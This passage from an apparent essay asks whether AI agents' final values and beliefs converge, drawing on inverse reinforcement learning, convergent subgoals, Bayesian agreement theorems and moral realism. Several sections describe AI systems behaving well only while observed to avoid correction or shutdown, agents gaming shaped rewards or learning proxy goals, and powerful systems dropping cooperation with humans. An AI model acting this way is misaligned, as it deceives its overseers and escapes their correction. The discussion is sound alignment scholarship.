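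(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, under the policy and under the action *a*. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total reward from each state under the policy, with later rewards discounted by γ. The inequality means that taking *a* once and then returning to the policy would never increase the agent's expected total reward.

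Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If an agent goes right and takes B, it may value B at 10 and everything else at 0, or B at 10 and everything else at 9.9. It may even value all four outcomes at 0, because an agent that is indifferent between outcomes could choose any of them. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They offered this as a heuristic, and it would give the wrong answer for an agent that only slightly prefers B.

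Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent should not care whether its reward comes in dollars or cents, or whether it gets a fixed extra amount in every state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious case, which they used to study "shaping", the practice of adding rewards to help an agent learn. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Replacing the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* with

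R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount.

For example, let Φ be the number of coins an agent holds, and let γ be 0.9. An agent that goes from no coins to ten gets a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it spends them all in the next step, it gets a penalty of 10, which the discount reduces to 9. If it keeps them forever, it gets a penalty of 1 at every later step, and these also total 9 after discounting. Whatever the agent does with its coins, the bonus and the penalties cancel. An agent with this reward function seems to value money, but it will behave exactly like one that values only vaccines. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from changing the reward's units or adding a fixed amount to it, no other kind of change is guaranteed to leave behavior the same in every environment.

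All these results assume that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. An agent that takes B may therefore want B and plan well, or it may want B least of all and plan so badly that it always picks the worst option.

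Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior makes it harder to infer what the agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Among the simplest explanations are an agent that wants nothing and just happens to do what it does, and an agent whose reward function gives it 1 for each action it actually takes and 0 for any other. A realistic description of a person, with plans and biases, takes a longer program. Another program of about the same length fits the same behavior by describing a person who wants the exact opposite and a planner that pursues the opposite of what the person wants. Their argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

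Observing the agent in more situations doesn't rule out the mirror image, because it behaves identically in all of them. Two agents could therefore act alike everywhere and have opposite values. Nobody would seriously interpret a competent agent this way, and with good reason. Reliably finding the worst option takes as much skill as finding the best, and it is hard to see why evolution or an engineer would produce an agent that sought the worst. But this argument relies on knowledge of how agents originate, which we don't get from watching the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any inference from behaviour to values needs "normative assumptions" about what an agent might want or how it plans. They observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

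### Choices made where goals part

If an observer can assume that an agent plans well, watching it in new situations helps a great deal in identifying its final values. Amin and Singh describe a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square called *x*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, and pass through *y* when doing so adds no steps. An observer can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. In one version of the maze, *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* at most four, and the agent goes to *y*.

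Amin and Singh then show that an experimenter who could set up any environment could recover the agent's rewards to any desired precision. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst outcomes by offering it choices between pairs. For each remaining outcome, the experimenter then offers a choice between getting it for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For example, an agent that values four outcomes at 10, 7, 3 and 1 is indifferent between its second choice and a gamble with a probability of (7 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 2/3 of getting its favourite. Each answer halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten answers fix that probability to within about one part in a thousand.

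Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic, but they also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for agents that act partly at random but favour better actions. One policy leaves the observer with one unknown number for every state. If the observer sees policies for the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, the rewards are fixed except for an added constant. Cao and colleagues explain that a single policy mixes what an agent gets now with what it expects to get later, and that changing the environment or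 the discount rate separates the two. (The coin bonus escapes this method because it depends on the move between two states, whereas Cao and colleagues assume that the reward for an action in a given state stays the same in every environment.)

We can tell a means from an end by checking whether an agent still pursues something once it is no longer useful for anything else. A miser and a vaccine maker both earn money while they have years ahead of them. If both learn that the currency will be worthless tomorrow, the vaccine maker spends all its money on doses, while the miser keeps his. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests a similar criterion for AI systems. On a strict interpretation of its definition, a system has a goal only if it pursues that goal even when doing so isn't instrumentally useful.

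The ton of steel that could become either paperclip wire or a vaccine tank is a good test for the same reason. If two agents who each receive a ton would both build tanks with probability 0.90 when their values are the same and 0.09 when they differ, the likelihood ratio is 10. Seeing both build tanks once would then raise the probability that they share values from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. In later work, Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a learner that acts for a human on a series of tasks and gets a demonstration only when its choice surprises the human. Tasks are useful when the learner's guess about the human's values leads it to choose differently from the human.

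This test can fail when an agent knows someone is watching. Ngo and colleagues argue that an AI system with unwanted goals may behave well during training, because high reward makes people more likely to deploy it and training less likely to change its goals. Good behaviour under observation would then be another shared subgoal. If the paperclip maker expects inspectors to shut it down for making wire, it will build the tank too, and the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1. An agent's choices are therefore most informative when it believes that nobody will reward or punish it for them.

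### Means that become ends

Agents that start with different values might come to share them if the means they all use become ends. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described how people come to value means as ends. Money is worth only what it will buy, he wrote, yet many people come to desire it for itself, and their desire to have it can grow while their desire for the things it would buy fades. Mill thought the same of power, fame and virtue. People at first value virtue because it brings them pleasure or protects them from pain, and later value it for its own sake.

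In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called such changes "functional autonomy". One of his examples is a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker, but he still longs for the sea. Allport argued that the longing had become a motive independent of the need that first produced it.

These cases are ambiguous. The sailor may have loved the sea from the start, and a miser may hoard because he is afraid of poverty, in which case money is still a means. A miser who refuses to spend anything even on his deathbed is better evidence for Mill. It would be strange to deny that people ever change in this way, since most people know someone who took a job for the pay and would now do it for nothing.

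This change does not necessarily make people more alike. Allport used functional autonomy to explain why adults' motives are so varied, arguing against psychologists who traced them all to a few universal instincts. Everyone needs to earn a living, but one person comes to love the sea and another cabinetmaking. Their shared subgoal leads to different final values because each becomes attached to a particular way of achieving it. For values to converge, agents have to become attached to the shared means itself, as the miser does to money.

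An agent that foresees this change has a reason to prevent it, just as it has a reason to prevent any other change to its final goals. People rarely notice such changes in themselves until afterward, but a machine that can inspect and edit its own goals might notice them earlier.

### The argument from selection pressure

The philosopher Nick Land argues for a much stronger claim in his essay "Against Orthogonality" (2013), that Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only real purposes. In his view, every final value in nature began as an instrumental one that grew out of proportion. If Land is right, the paperclip maker could not exist, because no real agent's deepest aim could be so arbitrary.

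The historical part of this claim has some support in biology. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes how evolution gave animals internal signals that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The animal doesn't need a plan for survival, because it dislikes the taste. So animals can come to value something for its own sake because valuing it helped their ancestors survive.

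But a preference can evolve because it aided survival without being a preference for survival or resources. People like sugar, love their children and enjoy sex, yet they also use contraception, and parents run into burning houses to save their children. Land's generalisation about nature also doesn't limit what engineers can build. A programmer can write a chess program that rates positions only by its chances of winning, even though winning at chess was never a means to the program's survival.

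In 2026 people on AI forums were still debating a version of the argument that relies on competition. An agent with an arbitrary final goal has to spend some effort on pursuing that goal and on keeping it intact while the agent rewrites itself. A rival that cares only about growth can put everything into growing. Suppose the two start at the same size, and the rival grows by 10 per cent a year while the first agent grows by 9 per cent. The rival is about two and a half times as large after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a millennium. On this argument, agents that want growth for its own sake eventually own almost everything.

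This works against a paperclip maker that insists on making paperclips every year. A patient one would also put everything into growth and make its paperclips at the end, so until then it would act just like the rival. Selection works on what agents do, so it can't favour one of two agents that do the same thing for different reasons, just as an observer couldn't tell them apart.

The patient paperclip maker still has to use some resources to remember its goal and to check that each rewrite preserves it. If this reduces its growth from 10 per cent a year to 9.9999 per cent, the rival needs more than 760,000 years to become twice as large as the paperclip maker. Defenders of the selection argument reply that growth would slow much more, because a mind that keeps revising its picture of the world would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. Nobody has measured the size of this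 effect. Competition could still remove goals that require an agent to use up resources early, along with goals that give it little reason to survive, which would narrow the range of final values without reducing it to one.

Selection can also favour something other than growth. Heylighen argues that natural selection made organisms competitive, while AI systems are selected for their usefulness to users. He concludes that AI systems have no drive for survival or dominance, and that flattery is the more realistic danger. He is right that selection doesn't always favour the same traits, but useful systems may still seek resources. A person who asks for a year of research wants an assistant that gets access to the data and keeps working, and an assistant can do both without an inherited drive for survival or dominance.

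Heylighen rejects this possibility too, at least in its extreme form. He argues that an agent devoted to one goal could never list everything that might get in its way, from termites to sunspots, let alone plan for it all. That is true, but resources are useful partly because the future is hard to predict, which is why people keep savings.

### When training rewards a means

Developers could also turn a means into an end without intending to. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a neural network towards behaviour that earned reward. Ngo and colleagues expect such a system to be more likely to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward, whether or not its developers intended them. The system doesn't choose which goals it learns, so its reasons for preserving its earlier goals may come too late to prevent the change.

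In one example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open boxes with keys. Each box needed one key, and the agent earned reward only for opening boxes. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use, because it had learned to pursue the means of earning reward.

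This is a small experiment, and the agent may only have had a habit of picking up keys. It also doesn't suggest that different agents would come to share a value, since an agent trained on another game would become attached to something else. But training on many different tasks could lead agents to share one. A system that treated keys as a goal would often lose reward, because keys help in only a few tasks. Acquiring resources helps in many, and Ngo and colleagues suggest that training might therefore reinforce it consistently enough to make it a goal. They note that it is no coincidence that acquiring resources is also on the usual lists of convergent subgoals.

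This is the most plausible route from shared subgoals to shared final values in machines, though Ngo and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. It depends on how the system is trained. If gathering resources takes time and the tasks reward speed, a system that takes only what it needs will earn more reward than one that hoards. The system may also learn several goals at once, including some that its developers wanted.

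Work on shaping shows precisely how a bonus for a means can go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They gave it a bonus for moving closer but no matching penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures in shaping to bonuses that lack the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With a bonus of that form, riding in a circle brings no net gain. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward was flawed, whereas in the key experiment the reward was correct and the agent still learned to pursue something else. Better reward functions would therefore prevent only some of these cases.

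### What the agents would then share

Suppose the change happens, and the paperclip maker and the vaccine maker each come to want power for themselves above everything else. If there are 100 computers in the world, the paperclip maker prefers a split of 70 to 30 in its favour, and the vaccine maker prefers the reverse. Their utility functions, U_A and U_B = 100 − U_A, rank all divisions of the computers in opposite orders.

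Their values have diverged. Before the change, both makers welcomed cheaper electricity, for example, because it meant more paperclips and more vaccine. Once each cares only about its share of the computers, every gain for one is a loss for the other. A shared desire to survive needn't have this effect, because both agents can survive.

Agents could instead want there to be as much power or intelligence as possible, whoever has it. They would then rank outcomes alike, so their values would have converged. But they would also agree to replace a hospital with a data centre whenever this increased the total, so few people would call their shared value a moral one. Mill drew a related distinction when he wrote that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to the rest of society, while the love of virtue makes a person a blessing to it. Both loves can begin with wanting something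 as a means, so coming to value a means for its own sake doesn't determine whether the result is good for anyone else.

### Cooperation as a shared means

Contractarians such as Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier have tried to get from self-interest to something closer to morality. They argue that agents with different aims all have reason to accept rules against violence and cheating, because each does better when everyone follows them. On this view, cooperation is itself a convergent subgoal. The paperclip maker and the vaccine maker both want suppliers to deliver and debtors to pay.

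A simple repeated game shows when such rules pay. Suppose that two agents trade in every round, and each earns 3 if both keep the bargain. An agent that cheats earns 5 once. The other agent then stops trading, and the cheater earns *w* in every later round. If an agent gives each round δ times the weight of the round before, where δ is between 0 and 1, keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating when

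3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δw/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/(5 − w)

If neither agent can take much by force, *w* may be 1, and the bargain is worth keeping for any agent that gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. If one agent grows stronger and its *w* rises to 2, the bargain is worth keeping only if that agent gives the next round at least two-thirds the weight of the present one. Once *w* reaches 3, the agent can take as much by force as it gained by trading, so keeping the bargain is no longer worthwhile, however patient the agent is.

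Contractarians have long recognised how much their arguments depend on people being roughly equal in power. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes based his case for peace partly on the observation that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist people or make people feel their resentment. He wrote that the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people who can contribute nothing to the bargain.

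Ngo and colleagues apply the point to machines. They expect that, at some point, a very powerful AI system would gain less from human cooperation than it gave up to keep humanity in good conditions. They compare humans to horses, which had much more to offer people before engines replaced them. Several equally powerful machines might still keep strict rules among themselves, but those rules would protect people only if the machines had some other reason to include them.

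Even agents that follow the same rules may do so only because they benefit. Their values would converge only if they came to care about the rules themselves. Mill thought people come to care about virtue in this way, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest machines might come to care about rules to win their rivals' trust. One way to test whether an agent cares about the rules themselves is to see how it treats Hume's creatures. If it treats them fairly when they have nothing to trade, cannot retaliate and have no powerful friends, it must have some reason other than the benefits of cooperation.

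## What theory shows about shared beliefs

Suppose two agents with different final values both want to know when a river will flood. The river floods on the same day for both, so the same forecast is best for both, and each can check afterwards whose forecast was closer. This is the basic reason to expect agents in the same world to come to agree on facts. Whether they do depends on their prior beliefs and how they interpret the evidence.

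### Two opinions about a coin

Before a bent coin is tossed, Ruth expects it to land heads 10 per cent of the time and Karl expects 90 per cent. Statisticians call a belief held before seeing the evidence a prior, and they often describe beliefs about a coin with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) spreads belief over every possible long-run share of heads, with an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Ruth's prior is Beta(1, 9) and Karl's is Beta(9, 1).

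Both watch 1,000 tosses, and 700 land heads. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, Bayes' rule turns Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), so the probability of heads on the next toss is

(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

This is 701/1,010, or 69.4 per cent, for Ruth and 709/1,010, or 70.2 per cent, for Karl. The gap after *n* tosses is 8/(10 + *n*), however the coin falls. It shrinks from 80 percentage points at the start to 40 after ten tosses and 0.8 after a thousand.

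### The merging of opinions

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that agreement of this kind is not peculiar to coins. Let *P* and *Q* be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe. The theorem requires that any event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*, and the reverse. The two people can disagree wildly about what is likely, as long as they agree on what is possible. Both then see the same observations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. Their largest remaining disagreement about any future event *E* is

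*d*ₙ = sup_E |*P*(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *Q*(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)|

Blackwell and Dubins proved that *d*ₙ goes to zero with probability 1, according to both *P* and *Q*. Parmigiani (2012) sums this up in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, writing that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data.

Some of the events *E* are very finely specified, and forecasters come to agree on those slowly. After the thousand tosses, Ruth and Karl differ by less than one percentage point on the next toss. But Ruth sees about a 39 per cent chance that the coin's long-run share of heads is above 69.8 per cent, while Karl sees about a 61 per cent chance. Halving a gap like that takes roughly four times as many tosses. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a similar pair of forecasters watching a coin with a 65 per cent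 share of heads. Their largest disagreement falls from 0.99 to 0.23 in 600 tosses.

The guarantee also depends on the forecasters' own probabilities. Both forecasters in the simulation spread their belief over infinitely many possible shares, so each gave probability zero to a share of exactly 65 per cent. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore does not cover that coin, and QuantEcon uses a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, to explain why the two still converge. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version that does not assume either forecaster is right. Either at least one of the two will be discredited, or their forecasts will converge. In this branch of probability, a gambler discredits a forecaster by betting at the forecaster's own odds and growing rich without limit, while never risking more than an initial stake.

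### Agreement without shared evidence

Ruth and Karl had different priors and saw the same tosses. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who have the same prior but have seen different evidence. Aumann proved that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

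To prove this, let *C* be everything that is common knowledge between Ines and Paul. Ines might have any of several pieces of information compatible with *C*, and her probability for the event *A* is *q*₁ whichever she has. The average over all those cases is therefore also *q*₁, so P(*A* | *C*) = *q*₁. By the same reasoning about Paul, P(*A* | *C*) = *q*₂. Since they share the prior P, *q*₁ and *q*₂ must be equal.

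Knowing each other's opinions isn't enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives a counterexample that can be pictured as a roll of a fair four-sided die. The event *A* is that the die shows 1 or 4. Ines learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Paul learns only whether it is a 4. If the die shows 1, Ines gives *A* a probability of 1/2 and Paul gives it 1/3. They disagree even though each can work out the other's figure.

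Ines and Paul can reach agreement by telling each other their probabilities, without saying what they saw. When Paul says "1/3", he makes it public that the die does not show 4. If the die showed 3, Ines would now know that *A* was false and would say "0". She says "1/2" again, so Paul concludes that the number is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

The agents must trust each other's announcements, though, and agents with conflicting final values often have a reason to lie. A difference in values can therefore keep their beliefs from converging. For example, if the paperclip maker and the vaccine maker are bidding for the same ton of steel, each gains if the other thinks the steel is brittle.

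The common prior is also a strong assumption. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because people who disagree may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

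### A prior for every computable world

Ray Solomonoff, whose work around 1960 started algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that could serve in almost any world. It mixes the forecasts of every process that a computer could simulate. A process whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simple processes count for more. Suppose the observations are a string of zeros and ones produced by some computable process μ. Let *M*ₜ and μₜ be the probabilities that the mixture and the true process give to the next bit being 1. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors, added up over all time, have a finite limit:

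Σₜ E[(*M*ₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ)

Here *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 347. The mixture can then be expected to make fewer than 35,000 predictions that miss the true probability by ten percentage points or more, even if it predicts forever. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011).

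Two agents might measure program length in different programming languages, which would give them different priors. Both would still converge on the truth, and therefore on each other. No real agent can do this exactly, because no computer can calculate the mixture.

A harder case is a world in which only some things follow a pattern. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others follow no rule. Earlier work had shown that the errors on the predictable bits still go to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that for some computable patterns these errors add up to infinity. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the paper's bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. Ideal reasoners would eventually agree on the predictable parts of such a world,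 but under this bound it could take them a very long time.

### Where the evidence enters a choice

Now suppose Ruth and Karl must each bet on the next toss. The coin will land in a covered tray with a lever that turns it over. Playing separately, each must decide before the toss whether to pull the lever. Ruth wants the coin to end up heads, and Karl wants tails. Each values the side they want at 1 and the other at 0.

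The expected utility of an action *a* for agent *i*, given the evidence *E*, is

EU_i(*a* | *E*) = Σ_s P_i(*s* | *E*) × U_i(*a*, *s*)

where *s* is how the coin lands. The evidence *E*, here the thousand tosses, appears in the probabilities and nowhere else. Bayes' rule revises P_i, but it contains no step that revises U_i.

| Chance of getting the wanted side | Ruth (wants heads) | Karl (wants tails) |
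|---|---|---|
| Before the tosses, leaving the coin | 10% | 10% |
| Before the tosses, turning it over | 90% | 90% |
| After the tosses, leaving the coin | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| After the tosses, turning it over | 30.6% | 70.2% |

Before the tosses, both would have pulled the lever, because each expected the coin to land on the side they didn't want. Afterwards, Ruth leaves the lever alone and Karl still pulls it. They now make different choices because their beliefs have become almost the same.

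Ruth's attitude to the lever has changed completely, but her final values have not, because she only ever wanted to pull it as a means to heads. An agent could also have a separate process that changes its final values as it learns, as humans perhaps do. The convergence theorems do not describe such a process, so they give no reason to think it would lead different agents to the same values. Even if an agent can learn moral truths, Bayes' rule can only lead it to believe them and does not change its final values to match.

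### When agreeing on facts settles what to do

If Karl had wanted heads too, the evidence would have ended their disagreement about whether to pull the lever. At the start, Ruth would have pulled it and Karl would have left it alone, each believing that their choice gave a 90 per cent chance of heads. After the thousand tosses, both would have left it alone.

This holds generally for agents who share a utility function. Let its values run from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the largest difference between two agents' probabilities for any event. Their expected utilities for the same action then differ by at most *d*. If one agent finds an action better than every alternative by more than 2*d*, the other agent will also rank it first. As *d* shrinks, they can disagree only about actions that are nearly equally good. For example, once the two vaccine makers pool their hospital records from different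 regions and agree on next winter's influenza strain, they will buy the same supplies.

Many arguments between people are of this kind. Two doctors who disagree about a drug usually both want the patient to recover, so a good clinical trial can settle what they should prescribe. A trial would not settle whether to spend the last ton of steel on paperclips or vaccine, because the two sides want different things. People who have often seen evidence settle arguments may wrongly expect that enough knowledge would settle any argument about what to do.

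### When the evidence does not bring agreement

Even belief convergence can fail. If Ruth had been certain from the start that the coin's share of heads was 10 per cent, she would have attributed the 700 heads to astonishing luck and still expected 10 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If Karl were just as certain of 90 per cent, *d*ₙ would remain at its maximum of 1 forever. Solomonoff's mixture has a milder form of the same problem, since it leaves out any process that no computer could simulate. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that a theory of learning needs "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs", and that these should come from evidence about how people behave.

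Beliefs can also fail to converge when agents are unsure what the evidence means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty or were reacting to something in the soil.

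In their model, two agents watch an endless series of signals and learn how often each signal occurs. If the long-run frequency is ρ, agent *i*'s final odds on state *A* against state *B* are

[P_i(*A*) / P_i(*B*)] × [f_i(ρ | *A*) / f_i(ρ | *B*)]

where f_i(ρ | *A*) measures how plausible agent *i* thought that frequency would be if *A* were true. Suppose two inspectors start at even odds and find residue at 70 per cent of sites. One thinks this four times as plausible if there is a weapons programme, and the other thinks it four times as plausible if there isn't. They end at 80 and 20 per cent. More readings won't help, because both already know how often the instruments find residue. They agree about what the next reading is likely to show, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would, but they don't agree about the weapons.

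Acemoglu and colleagues show that very little doubt about what signals mean is enough to cause lasting disagreement. In any model where two agents know exactly what the signals mean, one can add an arbitrarily small uncertainty that makes both nearly certain they will end up with significantly different beliefs. This depends on the kind of uncertainty. In their main example, disagreement lasts if an agent's probabilities for surprising signal frequencies tail off slowly, but not if they tail off as fast as in a normal distribution. Even when the agents' beliefs eventually diverge, they can stay close together for long periods first.

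Agents can also make the same predictions from different pictures of the world. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) point out that Galileo and Pope Urban VIII would have agreed about the date of an eclipse, because models with the Sun or the Earth at the centre made similar predictions about the sky. Astronomers on both sides even took the fact that the stars look the same size all year as confirmation, since it fits a stationary Earth but also fits a moving Earth if the stars are very far away. Evidence separated the theories only where their predictions differed, as with the phases of Venus. Similar predictions from two AI models therefore do not prove that the models represent the world in the same way, so researchers have to measure their representations separately.

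### Whether choices can separate beliefs from values

The coin example specifies what Ruth and Karl believe and want, but an observer who sees only their choices may be unable to infer those beliefs and desires. Someone who buys expensive flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may think it unlikely but expect to need money badly if one comes. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed this objection in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990).

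Expected utility depends on the products P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*). If we multiply the probability of each state by a positive number *c*(*s*), divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, every choice stays the same. A person who thinks heads is 70 per cent likely, and values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, will bet like someone who thinks heads is 50 per cent likely and values a dollar 7/3 times as much when the coin lands heads. The standard method of recovering probabilities from choices avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that the recovered probabilities then depend on the choice of prize. If the exchange rate between dollars and yen varies from state to state, assuming a constant value for dollars gives different probabilities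 from assuming a constant value for yen.

One could even describe Ruth's learning as a change in what she values. After the tosses, her choices depend on P(*s*) × L(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), where L(*s*) is the probability of the earlier tosses given *s*. Her choices alone don't show whether L(*s*) belongs with her beliefs or her utilities, so an observer could say that she still expects 10 per cent heads but now cares more about what happens when the coin lands heads. This description is strained, and anyone who asked Ruth for a forecast would have reason to reject it.

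The objection is correct, but it doesn't support value convergence. Multiplying by a positive number never changes which of two results an agent prefers in a given state. If the coin lands heads, Ruth prefers the lever untouched and Karl prefers it pulled. These preferences hold under all of these descriptions, before and after the thousand tosses.

### Whether training corrects values as it corrects beliefs

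Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a similar asymmetry affects how AI systems learn. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and that training then corrects both the belief and the reasoning behind it. Questions about the world have roughly one right answer, so training pushes very different systems towards it. He sees no such single answer for utility functions, since many of them are coherent. A system's goals may match the training score in every case the developers test but depart from it elsewhere, and no failed prediction would reveal the difference. Yudkowsky therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the values its developers intended.

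Critics reply that training can correct preferences too. Developers choose what to score, and they can penalise a cruel answer as easily as a false one. Further training can also refine what a system has learned. For example, a system that has learned never to lie will lose reward when it tells a murderer where his victim is hiding, and it can learn the exception from that. On this view, further training improves a partly learned set of values much as it improves a partly learned theory.

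The reply is right about behaviour that the training covers, but less convincing about the goals behind that behaviour. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may still behave well in training, for the reasons Ngo and colleagues gave, leaving nothing for the training to correct.

False beliefs can also survive training if nothing tests them. But if a system that is wrong about the surface of Neptune sends a probe there, the measurements will contradict its belief. It will then have its own reason to correct the mistake, because false beliefs make it harder to get whatever it wants. The system that wants digits of pi has no such reason to change its goal when it gets control of enough computers to calculate them, because it is getting what it wanted. Someone else has to notice the problem and still be able to intervene. How serious this is depends on how well the goals that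 training produces carry over to situations the developers never tested, which we can't infer from the asymmetry between beliefs and goals alone.

Even perfect feedback would give systems only the values that their developers reward. Those values can differ between companies in a way that facts, such as the boiling point of water, do not.

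## Whether shared knowledge would bring shared values

Ruth and Karl learned a great deal about a coin and went on wanting opposite things. Some people think learning about right and wrong would be different. If it is a fact that suffering is bad, as it is a fact that steel melts, an agent that knew everything would know that suffering is bad, and it might stop wanting what it had wanted before.

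### An argument in four steps

The hope that knowledge will make machines good usually rests on four claims:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Sufficiently capable agents would come to know them.
3. Knowing them gives an agent some motive to act on them.
4. That motive outweighs the agent's other ends.

The claims about truth and knowledge are enough to predict that capable agents will agree in their moral beliefs, which is a form of belief convergence. Predicting value convergence also requires the claims about motives, because an agent might know that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips and not care, or not care enough to refrain. Even if all four claims hold, agents would share values only where morality favors one option over another. If it permits harmless hobbies, for example, agents could still value different ones.

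Suppose someone gives each claim a probability of 0.8, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability that moral beliefs converge by this route is then 0.8² = 0.64, and the probability that values converge is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Agents could also share values for other reasons, such as similar training.

### Whether there are truths to converge on

Moral realists often compare ethics with mathematics. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) points out that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in that sense, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. She calls this "natural alignment", meaning that nobody has to force the AI to share human values.

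The case for realism rests partly on desires that seem mistaken even though the person has all the facts right, such as those of Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street defends anti-realism with a crueler example, borrowed from Allan Gibbard. Her "ideally coherent Caligula" wants above all to torture people. He has made no factual or logical error, his desires are consistent, and he has thought everything through. Street accepts that such a being would have no reason to stop. She adds that anyone really like this would be so unlike a human being that we should picture an alien rather than a Roman emperor.

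A realist can reply that Caligula does have a reason to stop and fails to see it, and most people would probably agree. But if the realist also grants that Caligula is coherent, as many do, nothing in Caligula's own thinking will necessarily lead him to change. Some realists add that anyone who has felt pain knows from experience that it is bad. Caligula is a difficult case for them too, since he has felt pain and chooses torture because he knows how much it hurts.

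If there are no moral truths, agents' values would need some other reason to converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that reflection would be enough. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. They may also reflect differently, with one trusting her first intuitions and the other giving up his for a simpler theory.

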